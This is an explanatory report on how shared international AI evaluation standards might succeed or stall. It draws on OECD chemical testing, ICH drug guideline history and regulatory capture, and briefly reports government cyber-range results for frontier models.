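# How shared international tests for AI could succeed or stall: lessons from drug and food standards

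## What harmonizing tests means and why regulators attempt it

Governments generally want to see safety test results before a company may sell a new medicine or pesticide, and each can have its own instructions for running the tests. A firm that sells in several countries can end up studying the same substance several times to answer the same question, using more animals for one country or running a longer study for another. *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals*, an account from APEC, the forum of Pacific Rim economies, finds waste in both the tests that companies repeat and the assessments that governments repeat.

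Repeating tests in each country is expensive, and the results can conflict. When a substance passes one country's study and fails another's, nobody knows whether the problem is the substance or the method. AI test results have also conflicted. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaMA 65B, an early language model from Meta, scored both 63.7 and 48.8 on a multiple-choice exam called MMLU. The difference came from the software used to ask the questions and mark the answers.

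Harmonization means making the technical requirements of different jurisdictions the same, or close enough that one set of tests satisfies all of them. It is well advanced for chemicals. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, publishes agreed test methods, and all 38 member countries and seven others accept the results. The OECD's *Testing of chemicals* estimates that this saves about €309 million a year and reduces the number of animals used. The OECD is assessing its own programme, but it is hard to doubt that the programme saves money and animals. In AI, the complaints that motivate harmonization are newer and vaguer. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes firms that cannot tell which of the many frameworks and standards they should follow, or whom to hire to check their compliance.

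### Three ways to avoid testing twice

Suppose country A requires a three-month study of a new drug in rats and country B requires a six-month study. If the two countries harmonize, they agree on one length, and one study meets both countries' requirements.

Under mutual recognition, each country agrees to accept the other's test results, inspections or certificates, whether or not their underlying rules are identical. Countries A and B can keep requiring studies of different lengths. B trusts a laboratory in A to run the six-month study by B's rules, and accepts its report. The company may still need a different study for each country, but it can have both done at home. Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016) stress in *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* that this is a modest commitment, since the importing country keeps its safety objectives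 and procedures unchanged.

Equivalence goes further in that B accepts A's three-month study in place of its own longer one, because A has shown that the shorter study protects B's patients just as well. The WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, which covers food safety and animal and plant health, requires an importing country to accept a different measure if the exporter "objectively demonstrates" that it reaches the importer's own level of protection. Because the exporter bears the burden of proof, the importer in practice has considerable room to remain unconvinced.

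A far more ambitious kind of mutual recognition allows goods made under A's rules to be sold in B without further checks. Correia de Brito and colleagues found only two examples, the European Union's internal market and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand, and both rest on unusually deep economic integration. The narrower agreements numbered more than 130 in 2016. Their effect on trade was positive but often weak, because most of the cost of selling abroad under foreign regulations comes from differences between the rules, which a narrow agreement leaves in place. Harmonization aims to remove those differences, but it requires at least one country to change its rules.

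### The test and the pass mark

How much a country has to change depends on which part of its rules is being negotiated. A test guideline sets out how to design, run and report a test. An acceptance threshold is the result at which a regulator allows, restricts or forbids a product.

The OECD system extends to medicines, where OECD test methods cover non-clinical safety studies, which do not involve patients. A guideline for a rat study specifies such things as the dose groups, the duration and the organs to examine. Suppose the study finds liver damage at ten times the dose a patient would take. That margin is perhaps too small for a headache pill but very likely enough for a drug against a fatal cancer. Two regulators can accept all the study's data and still disagree about whether the margin is enough. The words "for assessment" in the OECD slogan, "tested once, accepted for assessment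 everywhere", reflect a compromise in which a country must take the data into account but need not reach the same verdict as other countries.

Food law also separates shared standards from each country's decision about how much risk to accept. Under the WTO agreement, each member sets its own "acceptable level of risk" and may adopt stricter rules than an international standard if that standard would allow more risk than the member accepts. The governments that signed the agreement wanted more harmonization, but "without requiring Members to change their appropriate level of protection".

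The AI counterpart of the rat study is an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves under stated conditions. Some evaluations are little more than a list of questions with a marking scheme. Others give the model tools and a goal and let it work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI models, builds "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into without human help. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a range named Zero Energy, a company network whose designers planted no way in. Both OpenAI models solved it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that the newer model succeeded in all 12 runs.

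The test conditions matter as much as the score. AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the result measures the models' capabilities, not what a member of the public could get them to do. AISI had also noted that its ranges lacked the active defenders and the penalties for setting off alarms that an intruder would face in a well-defended network.

A result like this leads to no action until someone sets a threshold. In this case OpenAI had set one in its Preparedness Framework. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, reported that in September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that it could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in hardened systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI delayed public access as a result. The company set the threshold, judged its own model against it and chose the consequence,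 whereas a drug regulator would do all three itself. A government could accept all of AISI's measurements and still set a different threshold.

### Who evaluates AI models, and why their results differ

Developers test their own models, and academics, private firms and government institutes test them too. Several of the government institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, had studied more than 30 frontier systems within about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

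Different evaluators can give quite different impressions of one model. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from the private testing firm Irregular, found that the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges in one of the firm's suites, up from 17% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the hardest tier, "Elite". AISI's hardest range, by contrast, no longer stops the model. These findings don't contradict each other, since the tasks are different, but an official who had read only one of them would have a different idea of how much headroom remains than an official who had read only the other.

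Even on the same task, results depend heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and settings an evaluator uses to bring out a model's best performance. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about capability with no account of the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". It cites work by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, in which changing the elicitation on certain tasks moved results far more than changing the version of the model.

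Usually only one party reports how an AI model scored on a given test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 100,000 published results and found this was true for 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a test. Scores from different organizations could be compared in 181 groups of results, and in 94 of those they diverged by more than 5%. That sample is small and probably unrepresentative, and the 5% threshold makes no allowance for chance variation. A more serious problem is that 96.5% of results lacked at least one of the basic settings another laboratory would need to rerun the test, and a drug regulator would struggle to assess a study with such gaps.

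### When talks can produce a common test

Whether evaluators can agree on one method depends on what each would lose by it, even if it seems obvious that they should. Two small tables with made-up numbers illustrate the different cases. A higher number means a better outcome for that regulator, counting everything it cares about, including safety, cost and its standing at home.

| Which test should we share? | Regulator A | Regulator B |
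|---|---|---|
| Both use A's test | 3 | 2 |
| Both use B's test | 2 | 3 |
| Each keeps its own | 1 | 1 |

Each regulator prefers its own test because its laboratories are used to it and its old files are based on it, but both are better off with either common test than with none. The agreement also needs no enforcement, because once both use A's test, B gets 2 by staying and 1 by leaving. In a textbook on trade rules, Hoekman and Kostecki give the convention of driving on one side of the road as a clear-cut case for harmonization. Drivers hardly care which side they use, but regulators do care which test they use, so they have to divide the gain. They can take A's method for liver damage and B's for birth defects, or write a new test that is somewhat inconvenient for both. Even choosing between the two tests by coin toss would give each regulator an average of 2.5.

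Talks of this kind can still drag on for years, because a regulator may gain more by holding out than by giving way. If it gives way today, it gets a benefit of 2 a year. If it refuses for *k* years and then wins, it gets 1 a year while it waits and 3 a year afterwards. Over a test's working life of *T* years, that comes to *k* + 3(*T* − *k*), which is more than 2*T* only if *k* is less than half of *T*. Holding out can therefore be sensible when the test will last and the other side looks likely to give way first. It makes much less sense for a test that will be out of date in eighteen months.

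| Should we share a rule at all? | Regulator A | Regulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Common rule on A's terms | 3 | 0 |
| Common rule on B's terms | 2 | 1 |
| No common rule | 1 | 3 |

Here B does best without an agreement. B might be a government that has banned a product its voters do not want. Any common limit on the product, however strict, permits its sale, so B loses even when it writes the limit itself. Redrafting the limit can only move B's payoff between 0 and 1, while B gets 3 by refusing to agree. More research will help only if B's objection was about the measured risk. A cannot compensate B out of its own gains, because on B's terms A gains 1 and B loses 2, and on A's terms A gains 2 and B loses 3. If A stood to gain much more, it could offer a concession on some other matter, but B would then be agreeing because of the concession rather than the common limit.

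In real negotiations, regulators don't reveal how much they value each outcome, and one that would accept the other side's test has good reason to act as if it would accept only its own. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell for a long time whether talks are slow or have no chance of succeeding.

As a rough rule, countries can agree on test guidelines more easily than on thresholds. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) recommends that like-minded states set safety thresholds for frontier models (those at or near the most capable level of their time), because thresholds reflect how much risk a state will accept. It would open work on shared methods for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, to as many countries as possible. But it leaves standards for testing products to the like-minded group. There is good reason for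 that caution, because a test of dangerous capabilities shows whoever runs it what the model can do. A government that regards its best models as military assets may lose by letting a rival's evaluators test them, whatever protocol they follow.

### What would count as capture

Agreement can also come too easily when the companies that must pass a test have shaped it to suit themselves. Regulatory capture means that a regulator or standard-setter comes to serve the industry it oversees at the public's expense. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) also require that the shift be consistent or repeated and result from "the intent and action of the industry itself", which makes capture harder to prove. An industry may benefit from a rule because of luck, a regulator's mistake, or the rule's own merits. They cite the economist Roger Noll's point that every regulation moves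 money around, so anyone looking for winners will find some.

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the new federal railroad commission, because he expected the commission to become more inclined with age to "take the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have long quoted his letter as proof that the commission was captive to the railroads, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that one observer with a stake in the outcome predicted this.

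Four kinds of evidence can help show whether industry has influenced an international body that writes tests. Attendance lists show who took part in meetings and who never did. Budgets show who paid for the meetings and the studies. Records of who supplied the data also matter, since a committee that sees only company studies can consider only what companies chose to run. These three kinds of evidence can show that industry had an opportunity to influence the rules. To show that it did, a critic has to check whether the rules themselves changed in industry's favour without a scientific reason.

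Suppose a committee shortens a required animal study from six months to three. If its members reviewed old files and found that the last three months had never changed a decision, the cut saves companies money at no loss to patients. If a company asked for the cut and nobody checked the files, it is reasonable to suspect the committee's motives. A pattern of such unchecked cuts across many guidelines would start to support the critic's case.

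Industry involvement alone does not show that a shared test is biased. Drug companies sit alongside regulators in the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes shared guidelines for testing medicines, and they hold much of the data those guidelines must rest on. Similarly, an outside body that wants to test a closed AI model with its safeguards off needs the developer's help. Google's charitable arm funded the report by Faveri and colleagues on the burden of fragmented AI rules, which is a reason to read it with some care but not evidence that its findings are wrong.

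The public interest is the difficult part of the definition because someone has to decide what it is. Carpenter, writing for ProMarket, suggests judging it by the statutes Congress has passed. That works fairly well for an American agency, but a body such as the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, answers to no single legislature. For such bodies, the nearest substitute is the founding mandate, which is usually broad enough for both sides of a dispute to cite.

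Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence has reduced the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off than with no regulation, and strong when the public would be better off scrapping or replacing the whole arrangement. A shared test should be compared with the national tests it replaced as well, because a guideline that companies have softened may be much better than nothing but still worse than what the strictest country had before.

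## How drug regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on shared tests

In 1961 doctors linked thalidomide, a sedative that many women had taken for morning sickness, to severe malformations in thousands of newborn children. Governments responded by demanding much more evidence before a drug could go on sale. A US law of 1962 required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and European countries and Japan later wrote or tightened their own laws. The laws were similar in principle, but each agency decided which studies a company had to run. *The Public-Private Nature of Harmonization Networks* (Berman, 2011) describes how the agencies' detailed instructions diverged until companies were repeating tests on both animals and people.

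To find out how long a drug keeps, a company stores batches at a set temperature and humidity for months or years and tests them at intervals. ICH's *30th Anniversary Publication* (2021) describes this stability testing as the most urgent problem in 1990, because firms had to run several such studies to satisfy Europe, Japan and the United States. Agencies also had their own rules for reproduction studies, which thalidomide had made so important.

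The total cost of the repetition is hard to estimate. Berman cites an industry figure of $1.3 billion and 10 to 15 years to develop an average drug, but that estimate dates from two decades later and does not separate repeated studies from necessary ones. Patients in the second and third country also waited longer for the drug, and some people took part in trials whose main result was already known.

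### Why each party joined

The European Commission started the process by proposing three-way talks with Japan and the United States. The European Community had been harmonizing drug rules among its members since the 1970s and expected to finish in 1992. The Commission could therefore speak for twelve countries, and its officials knew how to run such talks. It was already negotiating with Japan, whose market foreign firms found hard to enter, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was holding similar talks with Japan separately.

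The FDA previously had little reason to cooperate, because the United States was the largest market and had the strictest standards, so foreign companies followed American rules anyway. By the late 1980s the agency feared that companies would start registering drugs in the unified European market first. At home, AIDS activists were attacking it for approving drugs more slowly than Europe did, and budget cuts had brought it close to collapse. In November 1991 the US government announced eleven reforms, one of which was harmonization. It expected the reforms to cut drug development from an estimated 9.75 years to 7, or to 5.5 for serious diseases. Berman concludes that the FDA joined mainly for its own bureaucratic reasons, which seems right, although the activists also wanted faster approval.

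Berman's account concentrates on Europe and the United States, and Japan's motives are less clear. Two large trading partners were pressing Japan's health ministry to open the country's market, and the ministry presumably preferred helping to write common rules to accepting each partner's terms.

The Commission had to persuade the drug companies to support the effort. Some managers cared more about immediate cash flow than about savings years away. European firms that had slowly established themselves in Japan did not want to make entry easier for their rivals. Still, the industry associations of all three regions gave their support, since they stood to gain from fewer repeated studies and more predictable rules.

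The regulators wanted drug companies to take part because the companies did about 95% of drug development, and multinational firms knew best where national rules conflicted. The European Commission had also worked closely with industry when it harmonized Europe's rules, and ICH largely copied that model. The international industry federation, IFPMA, ran the secretariat, and the three industry associations paid for it. Industry also supplied data.

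The World Health Organization (WHO) already had a mandate to set international drug standards, but the founders chose to work outside it. Most WHO members wanted affordable generics, which are copies of drugs whose patents have expired, and had little interest in rules for new drugs. Berman also reports that coalitions of members tended to block progress there, and that companies could not have been co-sponsors. The three regions held about 95% of the market for new drugs, so an agreement among them alone would cover nearly all of it. The founders' choice of members probably did more for agreement than any procedure, because everyone in the group gained from a common test and the countries that might have done better by refusing one were left out.

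Vamvakas's *EU Perspective on ICH* dates the founding of ICH to an April 1990 meeting in Brussels, hosted by the European industry association. The founders signed no treaty and expected to finish in three or four years. Members kept their informal promises, so nobody saw much point in a treaty later.

### How a guideline gets written

Any member or observer of ICH can propose a topic. A management committee sorts the proposals, and each June the Assembly of all members and observers decides which to take up. In principle every member must agree. If they cannot, the regulators alone may approve a topic by majority vote, but as of 2021 they had never needed to.

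A small group then writes a concept paper, ideally within 60 days, that sets out the problem and the issues to resolve. It may also write a business plan that weighs the costs and benefits. After that, an expert working group of regulators and company scientists starts work on the guideline.

| Step | What happens | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The working group writes a technical document | The group's topic leads |
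| 2a | The Assembly considers the document | All members, including industry |
| 2b | The document becomes a draft guideline for public comment | Regulators only |
| 3 | Each region collects comments and the group revises the draft | The working group, then the regulators' experts |
| 4 | The Assembly adopts the final guideline | Regulators only, by vote if they cannot reach consensus |
| 5 | Each regulator puts the guideline into effect at home | That country's authorities |

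Companies have the most power early, when their experts help write the text and their associations can object before the public sees it. After the consultation, the working group again tries to reach consensus, but only the regulators' experts then sign the draft, as Lindstrom, Bonelli and Szepessy explain in a presentation for the European Medicines Agency. A regulator that dislikes the result can still delay implementation at step 5. Most agencies issue ICH guidelines as non-binding guidance, and ICH cannot force them to implement the guidelines, although its articles now commit member regulators to do so.

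Formal votes matter less than they might appear to from the table. The experts meet for a week twice a year. Mike Ward, a former Canadian representative, credits much of ICH's success to conversations between sessions. A well-timed coffee break lets a delegation confer in private, and an evening conversation may reveal that an objection comes from a domestic law that the other delegations can work around.

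This process is slow. The revision of the guideline on reproductive toxicity ran from 2015 to 2020. In November 2019, ICH started revising its guideline on good clinical practice, which governs how companies run trials in people, and allowed roughly 36 to 42 months. The regulators adopted the main part in January 2025, after more than five years. Agnès Saint Raymond of the European Medicines Agency concedes in the anniversary volume that such timelines do not suit public health emergencies. Old guidelines also need replacing. GMP Publishing's *ICH Assembly Meeting 2025* reports that the Assembly adopted a new version of the stability guideline in Prague in November 2026, 36 years after ICH began with that problem.

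### One format for every application

Even when regulators accepted the same studies, they wanted them presented differently. European agencies asked for reports signed by experts, Japan asked for a long summary known as a *gaiyo*, and the FDA asked for detailed tables and analyses. Companies could spend months rebuilding an application without adding new evidence.

In the mid-1990s industry proposed a shared format, and in 2000 ICH agreed on the Common Technical Document. It has five modules:

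- Module 1 holds administrative information and differs by region.
- Module 2 contains the summaries and overviews.
- Module 3 covers the drug's chemistry and manufacture.
- Module 4 contains the laboratory and animal studies.
- Module 5 contains the studies in people.

Europe and Japan made the format mandatory in July 2003, while the FDA at first only strongly recommended it. ICH issued an electronic version in 2003, and the FDA began requiring it for new drug applications in 2017.

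This is about as close as drug regulation gets to a decision where choosing the same option matters more than which option is chosen. The format specifies where a company should put a study but not which studies to run, and no agency had to accept more risk by adopting it. Negotiating it still took several years, and another fourteen passed between the electronic specification and an American requirement to use it.

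Regulators can still reach different decisions from the same file. *The Distributional Effects of Transnational Pharmaceutical Regulation* (Berman, 2012) gives the example of the diabetes drug Avandia, which European regulators suspended while the FDA kept it on the market. Such disagreements are rare, but ICH does not try to prevent them.

### What harmonization has saved

ICH had produced 67 guidelines by 2021, but it is hard to show what they saved. In the thirty-year anniversary volume, former officials and company representatives credit ICH with ending duplicate studies and getting drugs to patients sooner, mostly drawing on experience rather than figures. In the same volume, Lembit Rägo, who heads an international medical research body called CIOMS, proposes that ICH pay academics to study how its guidelines affect drug development. Rägo describes this as a move from basing decisions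 on expert opinion to basing them on evidence.

The clearest savings are written into the guidelines. To test whether a drug causes cancer, companies used to dose at least 500 ordinary mice for two years. ICH allowed them to run a six-month study in genetically modified mice instead, with less than half as many animals. The total savings depend on how many companies have used this option, which these figures do not show. Critics argue that some other cuts to animal testing weakened safety.

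Launch dates are an imperfect measure of success because many things besides testing rules affect them. *The Impact of Price Regulation on the Launch Delay of New Drugs* followed 85 new drugs launched in Britain or the United States between 1994 and 1998, and modelled how long each took to reach 25 markets. There were 1,167 launches, about 55% of the possible total. The United States got 73 of the drugs and Germany 66. Japan, a founder of ICH, got only 13, fewer than New Zealand's 28.

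Those numbers do not prove that ICH failed, because many guidelines were new or unfinished and other factors also affect launch dates. A company may delay a launch where the government sets a low price, because other countries may use that price as a reference. Japan had also long wanted trials in Japanese patients. In 1998 an ICH guideline set out how a smaller "bridging" study could test whether foreign results applied to a local population, which removed one source of duplication. A simple comparison of launch dates before and after 1990 would not separate these effects.

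Countries that join ICH tend to receive applications for new drugs sooner, but they also tend to join when their markets are growing and their agencies are improving, and either change would attract applications anyway. Regulators still duplicate much of each other's work. A 2017 Medical Xpress article on research comparing national approval systems describes regulators assessing identical products several times and by different standards.

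The best data are on whether regulators follow the guidelines. ICH hired the Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science, a British forum for industry and regulators, to survey both groups. *ICH Survey Shows Wide Adoption of Guidelines Among Regulators, Industry* (Brennan, 2019) reports that 32 companies assessed 15 regulators and that implementation was highest in Europe, the United States, Japan, Canada and Switzerland. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, the reasons regulators had not implemented a guideline in the 2021 survey included a lack of capacity, conflicts with local rules and a poor understanding of the text. *ICH survey shows uptick in guideline implementation* (Eglovitch, 2024) reports that by 2024 adoption had risen among newer members and observers. Citeline's *ICH Guidelines* describes a survey of 64 guidelines, 19 regulators and 26 companies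 that also found strong compliance.

These surveys are good evidence that the guidelines are in use. They do not measure how many studies companies avoided or how many months patients gained, and companies supplied many of the answers. The definition of success also favours industry. A regulator that modifies a guideline counts as having implemented it adequately only if the change is justified and does not "increase regulatory burden". An agency that added a useful safety study could therefore score worse than one that added nothing.

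### Effects on countries outside ICH

ICH's guidelines are not binding, but they spread far beyond its founders. *Global harmonization through public-private partnership* (Dagron, 2019) describes them as having become global standards. WHO officials saw early on that most of the world had no part in writing them. The Pharma Letter's *ICH should include all WHO member states* reports that a senior WHO official at ICH's fourth conference discussed what the work meant for more than 170 countries outside the process. Regulators from many of those countries had agreed that ICH had "unique merits".

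WHO held a meeting in Geneva in September 2001 to assess the effects on these countries. According to Berman's 2012 paper, the main worry was manufacturing quality. ICH had set out to write rules for new drugs, but regulators were applying its quality guidelines to generics as well. A small firm making cheap medicines for its home market might have to rebuild its factory to a standard designed for rich countries, or close. WHO's report also recorded criticism that commercial interests drove ICH and made it hard to keep public health first.

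Berman cites Tim Reed's fieldwork in Romania, which found that local producers shut down because they could not afford to meet the European Union's manufacturing standards, which had absorbed ICH's. In India, public-sector vaccine plants that had operated for decades closed after failing WHO's tightened standards, often because their paperwork was deficient. Foreign donors can have the same effect without any change in national law. In Nepal, aid agencies buy most of the medicines for the public health program, but only from factories that meet international standards, and few small local firms can meet them.

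Berman blames ICH for much of this, perhaps too readily. ICH's guideline on manufacturing practice covers only active ingredients, not the whole factory process, and WHO's own standards had been moving towards American ones since 1969. Some of these plants would probably have faced stricter rules even without ICH. Closures also do not necessarily harm patients, since a plant that fails an inspection may be making poor vaccines. To judge the overall effect, one would need to know whether the replacement vaccines were better and whether people could get and afford them. Berman also finds that the guidelines generally improved the skills of the regulators and companies that adopted them.

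The political objection is easier to defend. In a briefing paper, the medical charity MSF wrote of a "creeping privatization" of international regulation that excluded developing countries. India later stopped WHO from extending ICH-style quality guidelines. India's many generics manufacturers help explain its opposition, since they would have to pay for upgrades while firms that already met the standards gained customers. ECA Academy's *India blocks further Expansion of the ICH Harmonisation* calls the opposition "amazing at first glance", on the grounds that every country should want high safety standards.

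### The reform of 2015

Until 2012 companies and regulators had equal numbers of seats on ICH's Steering Committee and decided by consensus, so a guideline needed industry's support until almost the end of the process. That year the committee agreed to give regulators the final say over adoption. From 2013 ICH also published its agendas and the working groups' plans in more detail.

A larger change came on 23 October 2015, when ICH became a non-profit association under Swiss law and replaced "Conference" in its name with "Council". It acquired its own secretariat, now funded by members' fees rather than by the three founding industry associations alone. Other regulators and industry groups, including makers of generics, could apply to join. ECA Academy's *Further Progress in ICH's Global GMP Harmonization* reports that ICH grew from 8 members and 2 observers in 2015 to 23 members and 38 observers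 by November 2024. China's regulator joined in 2017 and won one of the first elected seats on the management committee in 2018.

The reform dealt fairly well with the complaint that companies could veto rules for their own products, although companies still help to write every draft. It only partly ended the founders' dominance. In 2021 the founding and standing members, including the original industry associations, supplied 441 of the 759 experts in the working groups. Regulators that join now can influence future guidelines but must accept most of the existing ones as they are. Before joining, an agency should already have implemented the guidelines on stability, manufacturing of active ingredients and clinical trials, and it then has five years to implement five more.

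Patients gained the least from the reform. International patient organizations may apply to become observers, and ICH has consulted patients on revising its clinical trial rules, but in 2021 no patient group was yet a member.

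## Did shared drug guidelines weaken animal safety testing?

Critics of ICH say some of its cuts to animal testing removed studies that protected patients. Much of the dispute concerns the S1 guidelines, which cover studies of whether a drug causes cancer, and S4, which sets how long animals must receive a drug in studies of general long-term toxicity.

### From two long cancer studies to one

A drug can take decades to cause cancer in people, so clinical trials are too short to detect it. Companies give the drug to rats and mice for 18 to 24 months, which is most of the animals' lives, and count the tumours at each dose. Quick laboratory tests catch many drugs that damage DNA, so the long studies matter most for drugs that cause tumours in other ways, for example by disturbing hormones or suppressing the immune system. Regulators generally expect these studies for any drug that patients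 will take for six months or more.

Early in the ICH talks, the drug industry and European regulators proposed dropping the mouse study and keeping only the rat study. The FDA refused. It argued that substances that cause tumours in more than one species pose the greatest threat to people, and that companies can identify them only by testing more than one species. *Science, politics, and health in the brave new world of pharmaceutical carcinogenic risk assessment* (Abraham and Ballinger, 2012) describes the compromise that ICH reached in 1997. Companies still had to run the two-year rat study, but they could replace the mouse study with a six-month study in mice genetically modified to develop tumours quickly. ICH's experts acknowledged that nobody had validated the new tests for this purpose.

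There may have been little to harmonize. According to Abraham and Ballinger, regulators in North America, Western Europe and Japan had shared the same standards since the late 1970s. *EMA commentary on the ICH guideline for testing for carcinogenicity of pharmaceuticals* (2023), by the European regulators van der Laan, Andersson and colleagues, reports important differences in how regions applied the requirement. Both accounts may be right, since agencies can apply the same rule differently. But the regions could have removed those differences by all requiring two long studies, and they chose to require less.

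### Nine months instead of six or twelve

Companies run long-term toxicity studies to look for harm of any kind, such as damage to the liver or kidneys. They use a rodent, usually the rat, and a larger animal such as the dog. The regulators agreed in 1991 that rodent studies should last six months, but took another seven years to agree on a length for the larger animals. The FDA had required at least 12 months for those, as Spindler and Van Cauteren explain in *Duration of Acute and Chronic Toxicity Testing in Animals*. Europe and Japan accepted six, so some companies ran studies of both lengths.

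| Region | Non-rodent study before 1998 | Non-rodent study under S4 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 12 months | 9 months for most drugs, 6 or 12 for some |
| European Union | 6 months | 9 months, but 6 still acceptable |
| Japan | 6 months | 9 months |

To choose a study length, the three authorities reviewed their data and picked out 16 cases for joint study. ICH's *Duration of Chronic Toxicity Testing in Animals* (1998) summarizes the findings. In some cases, the second six months had added nothing. In others, animals showed harm by 12 months that they had not shown by six. The regulators concluded that a nine-month study would have caught this harm, or at least could have, but they could not agree whether these late findings mattered for patients. Nine months was an informed guess, since they were comparing six months with 12. It was also halfway between the two sides' starting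 positions.

The FDA could still ask for longer tests. FDA's *International Conference on Harmonisation; Guidance on the Duration of Chronic Toxicity Testing* (1999) suggests that 12 months of testing may suit a drug that is the first of its kind, or one for long-term use that the agency approves on the basis of short trials. Six months may be enough for drugs that patients take in short bursts, such as migraine treatments. The FDA invited public comments on the draft and received none.

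Whether S4 weakened testing therefore depends on the country. The standard study became three months shorter in the United States and three months longer in Japan, while European law still allowed companies to stop after six months.

### The case against ICH

A decade before his paper with Ballinger, Abraham made a broader charge with Tim Reed. In *Progress, innovation and regulatory science in drug development* (2002), they argued that regulators and companies used the language of innovation and scientific progress "to legitimize the lowering and loosening of toxicological standards". ICH presented weaker tests as good for patients because they would bring more innovative drugs, but Abraham and Reed found it highly implausible that patients would benefit. In *Reshaping the carcinogenic risk assessment of medicines* (2003), they applied the argument to cancer testing and concluded that faster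 drug development was coming at the expense of safety standards.

The best evidence for this view came later, when researchers tried to validate the engineered mice that ICH had already accepted. Abraham and Ballinger, who interviewed 53 people in industry, government and universities, found that about thirty companies provided the core funding for a $35 million validation programme. All nine members of its steering committee came from industry. The programme tested 21 compounds, of which 6 cause cancer in people and 15 do not. That selection is good for measuring how often a test raises a false alarm, which companies feared most, but poor for measuring how often it misses a carcinogen. A former senior FDA scientist told Abraham and Ballinger that regulators would have chosen different compounds.

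Researchers ran 32 tests on the six carcinogens, using several kinds of engineered mouse. The tests identified the carcinogen in 17 cases (53%), missed it in 9 and were unclear in 6. Companies also had to run the two-year rat study, so these results alone make the safety testing look weaker than it was. The fair comparison is between a rat study plus a short mouse study and a rat study plus a long one. An American government institute found that tests in engineered mice alone missed significantly more known or probable human carcinogens than the two long studies did, and that adding a rat study helped. A British expert committee still concluded that none of the engineered mice could replace the long mouse study.

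Companies could also choose which kind of mouse to use. One kind gave positive results for 60% of the drugs that companies had tested in it and submitted to the FDA. Companies rarely chose it, and industry scientists argued that it was too sensitive because grooming and wounds might cause tumours. The most popular kind gave a positive result for only 1 of 17 drugs submitted to the FDA, although most of the other 16 had tested positive both in laboratory tests for DNA damage and in the rat study. Regulators could probably learn little from a test that was so rarely positive, especially when the company had picked it. In the mid-2000s the European and American agencies recommended larger studies, with 25 animals of each sex at each dose instead of 15.

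Abraham and Ballinger interpret this as regulatory capture followed by a recovery, in which regulators acted once their scientific reputation was at risk. The same facts would also fit honest regulators who were slow to learn. Either way, ICH adopted a test before anyone knew whether it worked, then left companies to check. Nobody has shown that a drug caused cancers in patients that the old mouse study would have prevented. Such a case would be very hard to find because cancer can take years to appear and is hard to trace to a drug, which is also why companies test for it in animals.

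### What regulators and toxicologists reply

Defenders of the change say that they had learned little from the long mouse study. Mice develop many tumours without any drug, and they are more prone than rats to liver tumours caused by a rise in the enzymes that break drugs down. Van der Laan and colleagues also question the FDA's case for testing in two species. Antipsychotics such as risperidone cause tumours in several organs in both rats and mice, but through the same action on the body, so the mouse study mostly repeats the findings in rats. This argument is convincing where scientists understand how a drug causes tumours, but a second species still seems a useful check where they do not.

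Some rodent tumours arise through processes that do not occur in people, and others arise only at doses no patient would receive. A study that produces such tumours can delay a useful drug or end its development without protecting anyone. This argument is sound in principle, but it depends on deciding which tumours are irrelevant, and regulators have not always agreed. European regulators dismissed liver tumours in mice more readily than the FDA did.

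Fewer studies also mean fewer animals. For the drugs that the FDA approved from 2015 to 2019, companies ran 109 cancer studies on at least 65,000 rats and mice, or about 600 per study. EU law requires alternatives to animals wherever possible. People outside the drug industry also want to cut these numbers. *Reducing animal use in carcinogenicity testing* (2024) is by Van der Laan, a retired Dutch regulator, and Manuppello, of the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine, an American group that promotes alternatives to animal experiments. Of all the replies, this argument is the hardest to dispute, but it does not show whether patients are as safe as before.

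Fernand Sauer, the European official who chaired the first meeting of ICH's steering committee, defends the process. In a preface to *Global Approach in Safety Testing*, edited by van der Laan and DeGeorge (2013), he writes that regulators controlled the agenda and that any of them could block a guideline. The FDA's refusal to give up testing in a second species supports this. But most of ICH's defenders helped build it, and the experts were a small group who sometimes moved between regulators and industry. Joseph DeGeorge, for example, was the FDA's contact for the S4 guidance in 1999 and worked for Merck by the time the book appeared. Independent opinions were therefore hard to find, though this isn't evidence that the guideline was biased.

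### A trial run for dropping the rat study

In 2011 researchers from the main American drug industry association, PhRMA, proposed that companies could often skip the rat study as well. They had pooled data on 182 compounds from 13 companies. If a drug's earlier studies showed no suspicious tissue changes, no hormonal disturbance and no DNA damage, the two-year rat study would find no tumours 82% of the time. The researchers doubted that the tumours in the other 18% were relevant to people.

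That was hindsight, so in 2013 ICH asked companies to predict the results of unfinished rat studies. Bourcier, McGovern and colleagues (2024), who work for the regulators, report the outcome in *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study*. Each company wrote a dossier on what it already knew about its drug, including its biological target, its effects in a six-month rat study and any sign that it disturbed hormones or the immune system. The company then predicted the tumours and put the drug into one of four categories, only one of which called for a rat study. It had to do this before the unfinished study reached 18 months (reduced to 14 months in June 2016) and without using interim results.

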